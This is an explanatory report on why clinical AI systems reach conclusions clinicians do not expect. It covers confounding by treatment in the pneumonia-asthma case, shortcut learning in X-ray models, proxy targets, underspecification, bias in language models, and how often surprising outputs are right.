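# Clinical AI that reaches conclusions clinicians do not expect: risk assessment and management

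## What does it mean for a clinical AI to contradict human expectations?

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained computer models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the models learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious additional risk in pneumonia.

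In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described a counterintuitive rule that a model had learned, that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, and traced it to the intensive care that the asthmatics had received. Any clinical AI, meaning software that learns from medical data and then helps to diagnose, predict or treat, can reach an unexpected conclusion. This is an output, or a relation that the model has learned, that a competent clinician would not have predicted from the same evidence, whether it is right or wrong. The evidence is the patient's case, but the software and the clinician may use different parts of it, since the software reads the record while the clinician can also look at the patient.

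### Three kinds of unexpected conclusion

A model may learn a relation that contradicts medical knowledge, as with asthma. The relation is part of the model and affects its predictions for every patient with the relevant feature, so developers who can read the model can find it before anyone treats a patient based on it. Finding the relation does not show whether it is true. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on the old pneumonia data, it rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death. They suspected that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care, but left the question for further investigation.

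A single output may also contradict the clinician at the bedside. The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system could suggest more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. It also chooses each dose without considering the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressors that goes against usual practice.

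The remaining kind is an ability that no human reader has. For instance, an AI might tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, in which an eye doctor can see no sign of it. Clinicians would not expect the photograph to reveal the patient's sex at all, although the answer itself contradicts no medical belief. Data-driven systems can find new relationships between inputs, actions and outcomes, according to *Machine Learning AI in Medical Devices* (2020), a position paper from AAMI, an American medical technology association, and BSI, the British standards body. Because clinicians cannot check such a finding by examining the image more closely, it can be settled only by a separate reference standard, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course.

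The literature has no single name for clinical AI that contradicts human expectations. Caruana and colleagues wrote of "surprising patterns" and a counterintuitive rule, terms that suit relations inside a model. Researchers who observe clinicians at work count disagreements instead. A mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, distinguished "appropriate disagreements" from "inappropriate agreement", and other studies use the terms concordance and discordance, or conflict and confirmation. Someone who searches for only one of these terms will miss much of the evidence.

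### Surprise and truth are separate questions

An output can match what the clinician expected and still be false. Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A pneumonia model rates patients with cancer as more likely to die, as doctors would. | An image reader calls a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) a harmless mole, and the dermatologist had thought so too. |
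| **Unexpected** | An image reader calls a spot a melanoma when the dermatologist had taken it for a mole, and a biopsy confirms the cancer. | A pneumonia model rates patients with asthma as less likely to die. |

The lower row is difficult because its two cells call for opposite responses but can look the same when the doctor has to decide. The dermatologist in the left-hand cell should accept the software's conclusion, while the doctor treating the asthmatic patient should override it.

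*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or moles, first alone and later with advice from an AI that explained its reasons. The clinician's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 505 of 1,508 decisions. Because there were only two possible answers, one of them had to be right in each of these cases: the AI was right 359 times and the clinician 146 times. If the clinicians had always deferred to the AI when they disagreed, they would have been wrong 146 times, compared with 359 if they had never deferred. In practice, they rejected correct advice 160 times and gave up a correct diagnosis 64 times.

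Those proportions depend on who is disagreeing. The 15 clinicians who did better than the software's 80.4% accuracy were right in 26 of the 39 cases where they disagreed with it. This is partly because the researchers selected the group for outperforming the software, but it shows that no fixed rule for disagreements can suit everyone, even with one system and one task. Wies and colleagues also noted that a clinic cannot easily tell who its best performers are.

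Wrong outputs that surprise nobody also deserve attention. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee (2024) use the term "false confirmation" for cases where the software's output matches a mistake the clinician has already made. This happened 150 times in the melanoma data, and in 131 of those cases the clinician kept the wrong diagnosis. The software did not cause these errors, but it gave the clinicians no reason to look again, whereas an unexpected error at least gives a competent person something to object to.

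### How a model learns

Machine learning, in the draft guidance for medical devices from ISO (2026), the International Organization for Standardization, is the capacity of a system to learn from data instead of strictly following specific instructions. The pneumonia data show what that involves. They cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Each patient has 46 features, among them age, blood pressure, laboratory results and findings on a chest X-ray. One of the simplest models for such data is logistic regression, which has the form

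log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆x₄₆

Here p is the patient's probability of death, the x's are the features, and the b's are weights. A training procedure sets the weights by trying values, comparing the predicted probabilities with the deaths that occurred, and adjusting the values until the fit stops improving. A positive weight means that the feature raises the predicted risk. In the original project, the weight for asthma was negative, so having asthma lowered the predicted risk.

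Developers then test the model on patients it has not seen. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, which means that when one patient who died was paired with one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died in about 84% of pairs. This kind of test exposes overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new patients. It does not expose the asthma relation, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. A pattern that misleads doctors about untreated asthmatics can therefore still help the model score well.

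Most current systems use larger models than this one. A neural network may have millions of weights or more, and no single weight represents the effect of asthma, so the formula has no asthma term for a doctor to read and question.

### Four sorts of system

A *risk predictor* estimates the chance of an event. The pneumonia models are examples. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* discusses another, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which flags hospital patients at risk of sepsis. A risk predictor's output is unexpected when the score looks too high or too low, and the clinician still has to work out what to do about it.

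An *image reader* analyzes a picture, such as a mammogram or a photograph of a mole, and returns a label or marks a suspicious area. Developers usually train it on images already labeled with a diagnosis. The clinician can look at the same picture, which makes disagreement easy to notice, but the software may rely on features that people overlook.

A *treatment recommender* outputs an action. The AI Clinician, for example, was trained on the records of 17,083 adults in intensive care with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how its developers cut each record into four-hour blocks, and how the system assigns each block to one of 750 patient states and suggests a dose. The system uses reinforcement learning, which looks for the choices that lead to the best eventual result, in this case survival. When a clinician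 and the system disagree about treatment, it is harder to judge who is right than when they disagree about a diagnosis. A biopsy can show that a spot was a mole, but a patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody sees what the other dose would have done.

A *large language model* learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train it further to answer questions. It can propose a diagnosis, suggest a drug and summarise a record in the same conversation. The other three types of system choose from a range of outputs that their makers fixed in advance, whereas a language model can write almost anything, including a fluent argument for a false conclusion. Training on human text can also reproduce human mistakes. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, a news report, describes a study in which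 AI models showed biases also found in the medical literature. The study used simulated cases, so it provides little evidence about harm to patients, but it suggests one way in which software and doctors could make the same error.

### What sets learned systems apart from programmed ones

Medical devices have made decisions for decades. A portable defibrillator uses fixed rules to determine from the heart's waveform whether to deliver a shock. Its makers took those rules from clinical research and checked that they gave predictable results. AAMI and BSI argued in 2020 that data-driven systems differ from such rule-based ones in three ways. They learn, in that they can assess the results of treatment and predict how to improve it. They are capable of autonomy, since some could change their own processes and outputs without direct clinical oversight or traditional validation. Clinicians and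 patients may also find their predictions inexplicable.

Later documents kept the list but changed its wording. BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (BS/AAMI 34971, 2023) used the headings Learning, Autonomy and Inexplicability. The ISO draft (2025) changed these to Training, Level of autonomy and Explainability. The meaning of autonomy changed too. In the 2020 and 2023 versions, it is a system's power to modify itself. In the ISO draft, it is the ability to generate treatment options, select the best and carry it out with little or no action by the user. A "locked" model, which stays the same until someone updates it, has no autonomy in the first sense, but it could still have autonomy in the second sense if its maker let it give a drug unaided.

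Of the three differences, only learning is needed for an AI to reach an unexpected conclusion. The asthma rule appeared in a model that anyone could read and that only made predictions. Inexplicability makes such a rule harder to find, and autonomy can remove the person who would have objected to its result. The term "rule-based" can also mislead, because the system in the pneumonia case derived its rules, including the asthma rule, from data. AAMI and BSI acknowledged that a rule-based system may start from training data.

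ISO published the finished guidance in June 2026. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026), so it leaves out the systems with the widest range of possible outputs. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary for manufacturers, called the exclusion "conceptually leaky". Language models fit the document's own definition of a machine learning model, and a manufacturer can restrict one to a few permitted answers so that it works as an ordinary classifier. Manufacturers with such products will have to decide for themselves whether the guidance applies.

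### Hazard, harm and risk

The terms for the dangers come from ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The fluid-overloaded sepsis patient can illustrate the main ones.

*Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In this case, the harm would be fluid collecting in the patient's lungs and making breathing harder. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the recommendation to give this patient more fluid. A *hazardous situation* arises when someone is exposed to the hazard, such as when a tired doctor who has not examined the patient is about to order the infusion. If no one treating the patient can see the recommendation, it is still wrong but creates no hazardous situation.

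*Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. General AI standards instead define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a hospital's managers and a device maker can mean different things by the word. *Risk control* covers the decisions and measures that reduce a risk to a specified level or keep it there. The maker could cap the dose that the software may suggest, require the doctor to record signs of fluid overload before the advice appears, or print a warning in the manual. The risk that remains after these measures is the *residual risk*.

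A system's *intended use* is the use its maker specifies, typically including the condition, the patients, the users and the setting. For a system like the AI Clinician, it might be advising doctors, who make the final decision, on treating adults with sepsis in intensive care. Advice on fluids for a child on a general ward would fall outside that use, even if the dose looked sensible.

None of these definitions includes surprise, but it affects the probability of harm. A doctor at the bedside may well stop advice to give large amounts of fluid to a visibly swollen patient because it is alarming, but could accept a dose that is only slightly too high. Surprise can also raise the probability of harm if it leads the doctor to refuse a dose that looks odd but is correct.

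## Why do systems trained on patient data learn things clinicians would not expect?

Medical records describe patients whom doctors had already examined and treated. A model trained on them learns how those patients fared under that care, in those hospitals, as the staff recorded it. Doctors usually want to know something else, such as how dangerous the illness is or what would happen if they sent the patient home. A pattern that accurately predicts how treated patients fared can be badly wrong about these questions.

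### Confounding by treatment

The pneumonia data came from records that the company MediQual collected for a commercial product, mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. The records covered 78 hospitals in 23 US states between July 1987 and December 1988. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the pneumonia cases. Treating more patients at home would save money and be more comfortable for most of them.

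One of the eight methods produced rules that a person could read, including the asthma rule. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Doctors then treat them as high-risk patients and admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. The 2015 paper states the explanation as fact, but in the later account the doctors said "probably", so it seems to rest on their judgement and not on a count of who received what care.

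This is confounding by treatment. Doctors are alarmed by asthma, so they give these patients intensive care, which prevents deaths. None of the 46 features in the data records a treatment, so the model has data on the asthma and the survival but not on the care that connects them. A treatment recommender can go wrong in a similar way when doctors act on something they notice at the bedside but don't record.

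Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they do not, while 11% of other patients die. Suppose also that every asthmatic in the records got intensive care. The model compares 5% with 11%. In a logistic regression with asthma as its only feature, the weight for asthma would be

log(0.05 / 0.95) − log(0.11 / 0.89) ≈ −0.85

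Without intensive care, 20% of the asthmatics would have died instead of 5%, and the same calculation would give about +0.70, so the care has reversed the sign. If a hospital sent home everyone whose predicted risk was below 8%, it would send home the asthmatics, and 200 of every 1,000 would die where the model predicted 50. A test on more records from the same hospitals would again miss the problem, because the asthmatics in those records received intensive care and about 5% of them died, as predicted.

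The sign of the association also depends on how often doctors give asthmatics intensive care. With the same figures, asthma looks protective when more than 60% of asthmatics get it and harmful when fewer do. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore produce models in which asthma has opposite effects on predicted risk.

If every asthmatic was treated alike, more data of the same kind would not help, since the 20% figure would not appear in the records. Caruana gave another example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, its records cannot show what happens to these patients without it.

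The effect was smaller in the real data than in the invented example. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) returned to the pneumonia records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and estimated each feature's effect after adjusting for the others. A history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%.

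#### Why the team rejected the neural network

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided it was too risky to use on patients. Its advantage over logistic regression on these data was small, about 0.02 of AUC according to Caruana and colleagues, although on a second pneumonia dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Cooper and colleagues instead measured the share of patients predicted to survive who died, and found that all eight models were within one percentage point of each other over the range they examined.

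The team could not interpret the network's 600 or so weights but assumed that the network had learned the same pattern as the rules. They could have corrected for that, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they were more worried about patterns they did not know of. In a hypothetical case from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The team chose models it could interpret, such as logistic regression, whose asthma weight the developers could see and change.

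Later work gave some support to this caution. The old rules had missed the chest pain relation and a similar one for heart disease that the newer model revealed. Caruana believes the old network had learned both, though he is inferring this from the data the two models shared.

He also argues that none of these relations can be judged right or wrong without considering the model's intended use. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for patients who survive needs to predict how many will die under the care they normally get. Asthmatics do die less often under that care, so the original model would serve the insurer well, and correcting the asthma term would make its forecasts worse. But for a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic, the same model is unsafe because its prediction assumes the patient will get the usual care, which is what the doctor is deciding.

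#### Traces of a doctor's judgement

The tests doctors order also reflect their opinions of the patient. In the pneumonia data, the model rated patients as safer when their records had no value for blood urea, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Caruana and colleagues suggested that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. That is plausible, but the database used zero for both missing and normal values, as Cooper and colleagues had noted, so some of those patients may have had normal urea. Heart rate had the same problem, with a value of zero recorded for 91% of patients.

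### Treatment thresholds

Asthma is either present or absent, but many of the features that guide treatment are measurements on a scale, and doctors often act when a measurement passes a round number. For example, APACHE II and SOFA, two common scores for the severity of illness in intensive care, both have a cut-off at 3.5 milligrams per decilitre for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear.

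Suppose, again with invented figures, that untreated patients just below such a cut-off have a 20% risk of death and those just above it have a 21% risk, and that treatment halves the risk. If doctors treat only the patients above the cut-off, the recorded death rates will be 20% below it and 10.5% above it. A model trained on these records learns to predict a much lower risk of death for patients with slightly worse kidney function.

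Lengerich and colleagues looked for this pattern in the pneumonia data and in three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The versions span about three decades and contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. The researchers used a generalized additive model, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

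This model resembles logistic regression, except that each feature has a curve instead of a single weight. The curve for creatinine can rise, fall or jump, and a person can look at it separately from the others. The researchers built the curves from decision trees because trees can reproduce sudden jumps that smoother methods would blur. They refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the data to see which details were stable.

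They then ran two automatic tests on every curve. To look for jumps, they replaced a short stretch of the curve with a straight line and checked whether the original fitted the outcomes better. To look for reversals, they found the points where the curve changed direction and kept only the peaks. Valleys are usually harmless, because many measurements have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides. Past a peak, however, risk falls as the measurement gets more abnormal, which is hard to explain by biology alone.

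In the newest MIMIC data, risk peaked at moderately raised creatinine levels, between 3 and 5, and fell at higher levels. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of round-the-clock dialysis, rose sharply at a level of 3 and again at 6. The reversal in risk was stronger than in the previous version of the database, so better treatment may have made the data more misleading.

The sodium curve was similar. The risk of death was low in the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre and rose above 145, but started to fall at 150. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. This pattern appeared in all three versions. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards.

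Other effects had faded. In the oldest version, risk rose steeply as blood urea went from 20 to 35 and then levelled off, but this rise was much smaller in the recent data. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had also smoothed out, though one at 80 remained. A model trained on old records can therefore reflect habits that doctors have since given up.

Lengerich and colleagues also used simulations to check that treatment alone could produce such shapes. They combined four assumptions about the benefit of treatment with two about how strictly doctors follow a cut-off. Strict adherence could produce a sudden drop in risk at the cut-off, while looser adherence produced a hump.

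None of this proves that the cut-offs caused the patterns in the real data. MIMIC comes from the intensive care units of one hospital, and some jumps may reflect a shortage of patients at extreme values. Many patients with very high creatinine may also have been on regular dialysis for long-standing kidney failure, and they differ from patients whose kidneys have just failed. The researchers say prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause.

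A model can do harm whatever the cause of the pattern it learned. A hospital that ranked patients by predicted risk could put someone with severe kidney failure behind someone with a moderate case, delaying the treatment that had made severe cases look safe. Lengerich and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which software aims for the creatinine levels that the model rates as low-risk and recommends keeping a patient's creatinine high.

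### Shortcuts in images

A system that reads medical images can go wrong because it learns whatever separates the images labeled "disease" from the rest, which may have nothing to do with the disease.

In 2020, many research groups reported that their software could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this type of system and examined what it had learned. Like the earlier groups, they took negative and positive images from different places. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital, and the 408 positive ones came from websites and figures in scientific papers. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering or the way patients stood, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

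The models did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers considered other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better on the Spanish images. Counting a patient as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray did not close the gap either.

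They next used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the small letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. To check whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. In the pair they published, the swap raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

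Models trained only on images from one region, Valencia, also did badly on outside data, though DeGrave and his colleagues had expected them to take fewer shortcuts. The positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, and the two sets were collected at different times.

A model that performs well at a new hospital may still be relying on a shortcut. A neural network can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and this ability carries over between hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could use sex to help predict the disease and perform well at the new one without detecting signs of infection. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

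Those models date from the first year of the pandemic, but later work found further shortcuts in the same kind of data. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that models can also use an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, as shortcuts. Cropping out the letters would not remove these, because they are properties of the whole image.

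Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) set out to show how easily models learn things clinicians would not expect. They trained models on thousands of knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, which a knee X-ray should not reveal, and the models did better than chance. According to Dartmouth Health, the researchers' hospital system, such models can draw on differences in X-ray equipment or on markers of the clinic where the image was taken. If people at one clinic eat differently from people at another, a model that recognizes the clinic can use it to predict diet.

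The researchers tried to remove these clues with only marginal success, because the models learned other patterns instead. One model could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The shortcut was obvious because the diet question was absurd. If the same models had predicted something medically plausible, such as future arthritis, readers might have mistaken the result for a discovery.

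### Proxy targets

Problems can come from the outcome that developers train a model to predict, as well as from the input features discussed so far. The outcome they care about is often missing from the records, so they use a measurable proxy that they hope will stand in for it.

The pneumonia project aimed to identify patients who would be safe at home, but its database contained only people in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained their rules to predict death in hospital instead. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labeled "low risk". One set of rules met this standard on the test data, labeling 1,521 of 4,352 patients as low risk, of whom 15 died.

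This is less reassuring than it looks, because all 1,521 patients had been treated in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that using the rules as planned meant assuming that such patients would die no more often at home. The doctors doubted that assumption for asthmatics. The database also recorded anyone who left hospital alive as a survivor, even if they died the next day.

Cooper, Abraham and colleagues later tried a better target in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), using data on 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some as outpatients. They predicted "dire outcomes", which included death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. Under this definition, an asthmatic who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care no longer counted as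 a success. The target still depended partly on treatment, since a patient whose early care had prevented respiratory failure would look as though they had never been in danger.

The best-known proxy in healthcare is cost, used as a measure of how sick people are. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software's scores predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more, though a doctor would expect a high score to mean that the patient was very sick.

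Sicker patients cost more on average, but cost also depends on whether people can get care and how the health system treats them. "Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019) reports on software that used predicted cost to identify patients for a program offering extra care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients, although race was not among its inputs. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

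The software predicted costs accurately for both groups, so testing its cost predictions would not have revealed the error. The researchers found it only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

### Underspecification

Even with sound data and a sensible target, training may not determine which model developers get. Many different models can fit the same data equally well, and developers cannot choose between them by testing on similar data. Researchers call this underspecification.

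The eight pneumonia models are an early example. Their error rates were nearly the same, but they used anywhere from six to all 46 features. Every model whose features Cooper and colleagues listed included cancer, breathing rate, mental state, blood urea and blood acidity, and all but one included age. The exception, a type of Bayesian network, could not pick out a low-risk group smaller than 36% of the patients, which the researchers traced to the missing age feature. A hospital that looked only at the error rates would not have known which models took asthma into account, or what risk they would predict for a patient with asthma.

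Models with the same design can still learn different things. Training usually starts from random weights, and different starting weights produce a different finished model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification presents challenges for credibility in modern machine learning*, trained several copies of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. They scored about the same on the usual test images, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

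Developers would normally release one copy of such a system, and the ordinary test would not show them which copies work well with the new camera. A hospital with that camera could then get poor results from software that had passed every test its makers ran. For the same reason, a safety check on one version does not automatically apply to a retrained version, even if the design, the data and the main test score are unchanged.

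Underspecification may also help explain why it was so hard to remove shortcuts from the knee X-rays. If many combinations of clues lead to the same score, blocking one leaves the others available.

### Irrelevant details and language models

A risk predictor accepts a fixed list of features, so a patient's spelling cannot affect its output. A large language model takes in the whole text of a case and computes its answer from every word and stray space. Its training text contains many associations between how people write, who they are and what happens to them, and the model can learn these along with medical knowledge.

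In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They added typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or colorful language, such as slang, exclamations and dramatic wording, and changed or removed references to the patient's gender. They asked four language models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or have further tests. The altered messages led to 7% to 9% more recommendations to stay at home, and colorful language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men, even after the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

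A doctor would not expect a double space in a patient's message to affect the advice on whether someone with chest pain needs to be seen. The error is hard to notice because each patient sends only one version of a message, and nobody sees the advice a tidier version would have received. People who write less fluently or are frightened would be the most exposed to it.

Descriptions of the patient can have a similar effect. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. They presented each case once without a social description and 31 times with labels such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high income", without changing the clinical details. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers.

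The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors judged necessary. They suggested advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labeled as high-income, and often suggested only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. A single word unrelated to the symptoms could therefore change a recommendation.

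Some of these details can matter in care. A doctor may have good reason to keep a homeless patient in hospital overnight when a patient with a warm bed could go home. A changed recommendation is not always a mistake, so the comparison with doctors' judgements is stronger evidence of error than the change alone. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the percentages may not hold for the systems clinicians use now.

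## When is the unexpected conclusion the correct one?

A hospital that told its staff to ignore any output that surprised them could avoid the asthma error and others like it, but its staff would also ignore surprising outputs that were right. The harm from this policy depends on how often the system is right when it contradicts a clinician. For a yes-or-no question, simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how often that happens.

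Suppose a clinician is right 85% of the time and a system 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a case that misleads the clinician is no more likely than any other to mislead the system. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The system alone is right in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases, and the clinician alone in 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5%. The system's share of the disagreements is therefore

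0.135 / (0.135 + 0.085) ≈ 61%

A clinician who always gave way would make fewer errors overall but would abandon 85 correct answers in every 1,000 cases.

The 61% changes a great deal with the assumptions, as these invented cases show.

| Assumption | How often they disagree | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician 85%, system 90%, independent errors | 22% | 61% |
| Same accuracies, but both are wrong together in 5% of cases | 15% | 67% |
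| System drops to 70% on unfamiliar patients | 36% | 29% |
| Clinician drops to 60% on an unfamiliar condition | 42% | 86% |
| 1% of patients have the disease, and only the system reports it | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% of patients have the disease, and only the clinician reports it | 13.5% | 99.4% |

Clinicians and AI rarely make independent errors, because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for both. Shared errors make disagreements rarer, and the more accurate party is right in a larger share of those that remain. In the melanoma experiment, the clinician and the AI were both wrong 150 times, and the AI was right in 71% of disagreements. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 100 times, and the AI would have been right in 68% of disagreements.

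When a disease is rare, the direction of the disagreement matters more than overall accuracy. The last two rows assume that the system is right about 90% of both sick and healthy patients, and the clinician about 85% of both. Among 100,000 patients, the system would flag 8,550 whom the clinician thought healthy, and only 135 of them would be sick. A clinician who dismissed all of these alarms would nearly always be right but would miss the 135 sick patients. Finding one of them takes about 63 follow-up tests, which may be reasonable for a blood test but not for surgery.

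### What counts as being right

A figure such as "90% accurate" means that the system agreed with some reference standard 90% of the time. If developers score a system against the opinions of the clinicians it is meant to help, every disagreement counts as an error by the system, even when the system is right. For example, if the system detects a tumour that the clinicians all missed, the finding counts as a false alarm.

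A panel of experts can judge the case without knowing what the system or the first clinician concluded, much as breast-screening programmes send disagreements to arbitration. This works when people can see the relevant evidence. A biopsy examines the tissue itself, but doctors usually take one only where they already suspect disease, so a spot that only the system flags may never be biopsied. Later outcomes such as death don't depend on an expert's opinion of the image, but they take time to appear and treatment can change them.

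Even for a familiar diagnosis, developers can face a choice about what an AI should predict. A heart attack, in the narrow sense, is a new blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) asked which recorded variable an AI should predict in place of the blockage itself, such as troponin, a protein that dying heart muscle releases into the blood, or a particular change in the heart's electrical tracing. Troponin also rises with other kinds of heart damage, so a model could predict troponin correctly while a cardiologist looking for a blockage considered it wrong.

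Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, but patients with the same grade can report very different amounts of pain, and average pain differs between racial and income groups even after adjusting for severity. In 2021 Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score for each knee from the X-ray, rather than the radiologist's grade. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that they trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295.

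The network predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity, according to *Assessing Pain Research*. Training a network only to copy the radiologists' grades would not have rewarded it for finding what the grades leave out. The result suggests that some pain that seemed unrelated to the state of the joint has visible causes in the knee, which could affect who gets treatment.

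Another explanation is possible, because models have also predicted from knee X-rays whether people avoid beer. A network might predict pain well by recognizing the clinic or the patient's race, if either is associated with pain. To rule out race, researchers would check whether the score also predicts pain among patients of the same race. Pain scores are a better standard than radiologists' grades for finding out what hurts, but they do not show which feature in the image is responsible.

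### Patients who never had the test

Hospital records often cannot show whether the clinician or the system was right, because the clinician's decision determines whether there is a result to check. If a doctor sends a patient home when the system would have ordered a test, nobody knows what the test would have found. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

It can be written in terms of what the doctor sees. Let X be the information in the record and Z what the doctor notices but nobody records, such as how ill the patient looks. Let T = 1 if the doctor orders the test and Y = 1 if it is positive. A model trained on test results learns

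P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1)

but a hospital that wants to find missed cases needs P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0), the chance of a positive result among the patients whom doctors chose not to test. If doctors use Z well, the second probability is lower than the first. The model will then rate untested patients as too risky, and its disagreements with the doctors will look like missed diagnoses.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied this problem using 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterization, which looks directly for a blockage in the heart's arteries, in 2.9% of visits. Only 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result. They trained a model to predict that result from 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived.

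Unnecessary tests were the easier error to find because the tested patients had results. Among the tenth of tested patients whom the model rated lowest-risk, about 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% among the highest-risk tenth. The researchers estimated that 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Doctors had expected these tests to be worthwhile, but the model predicted otherwise and was largely correct.

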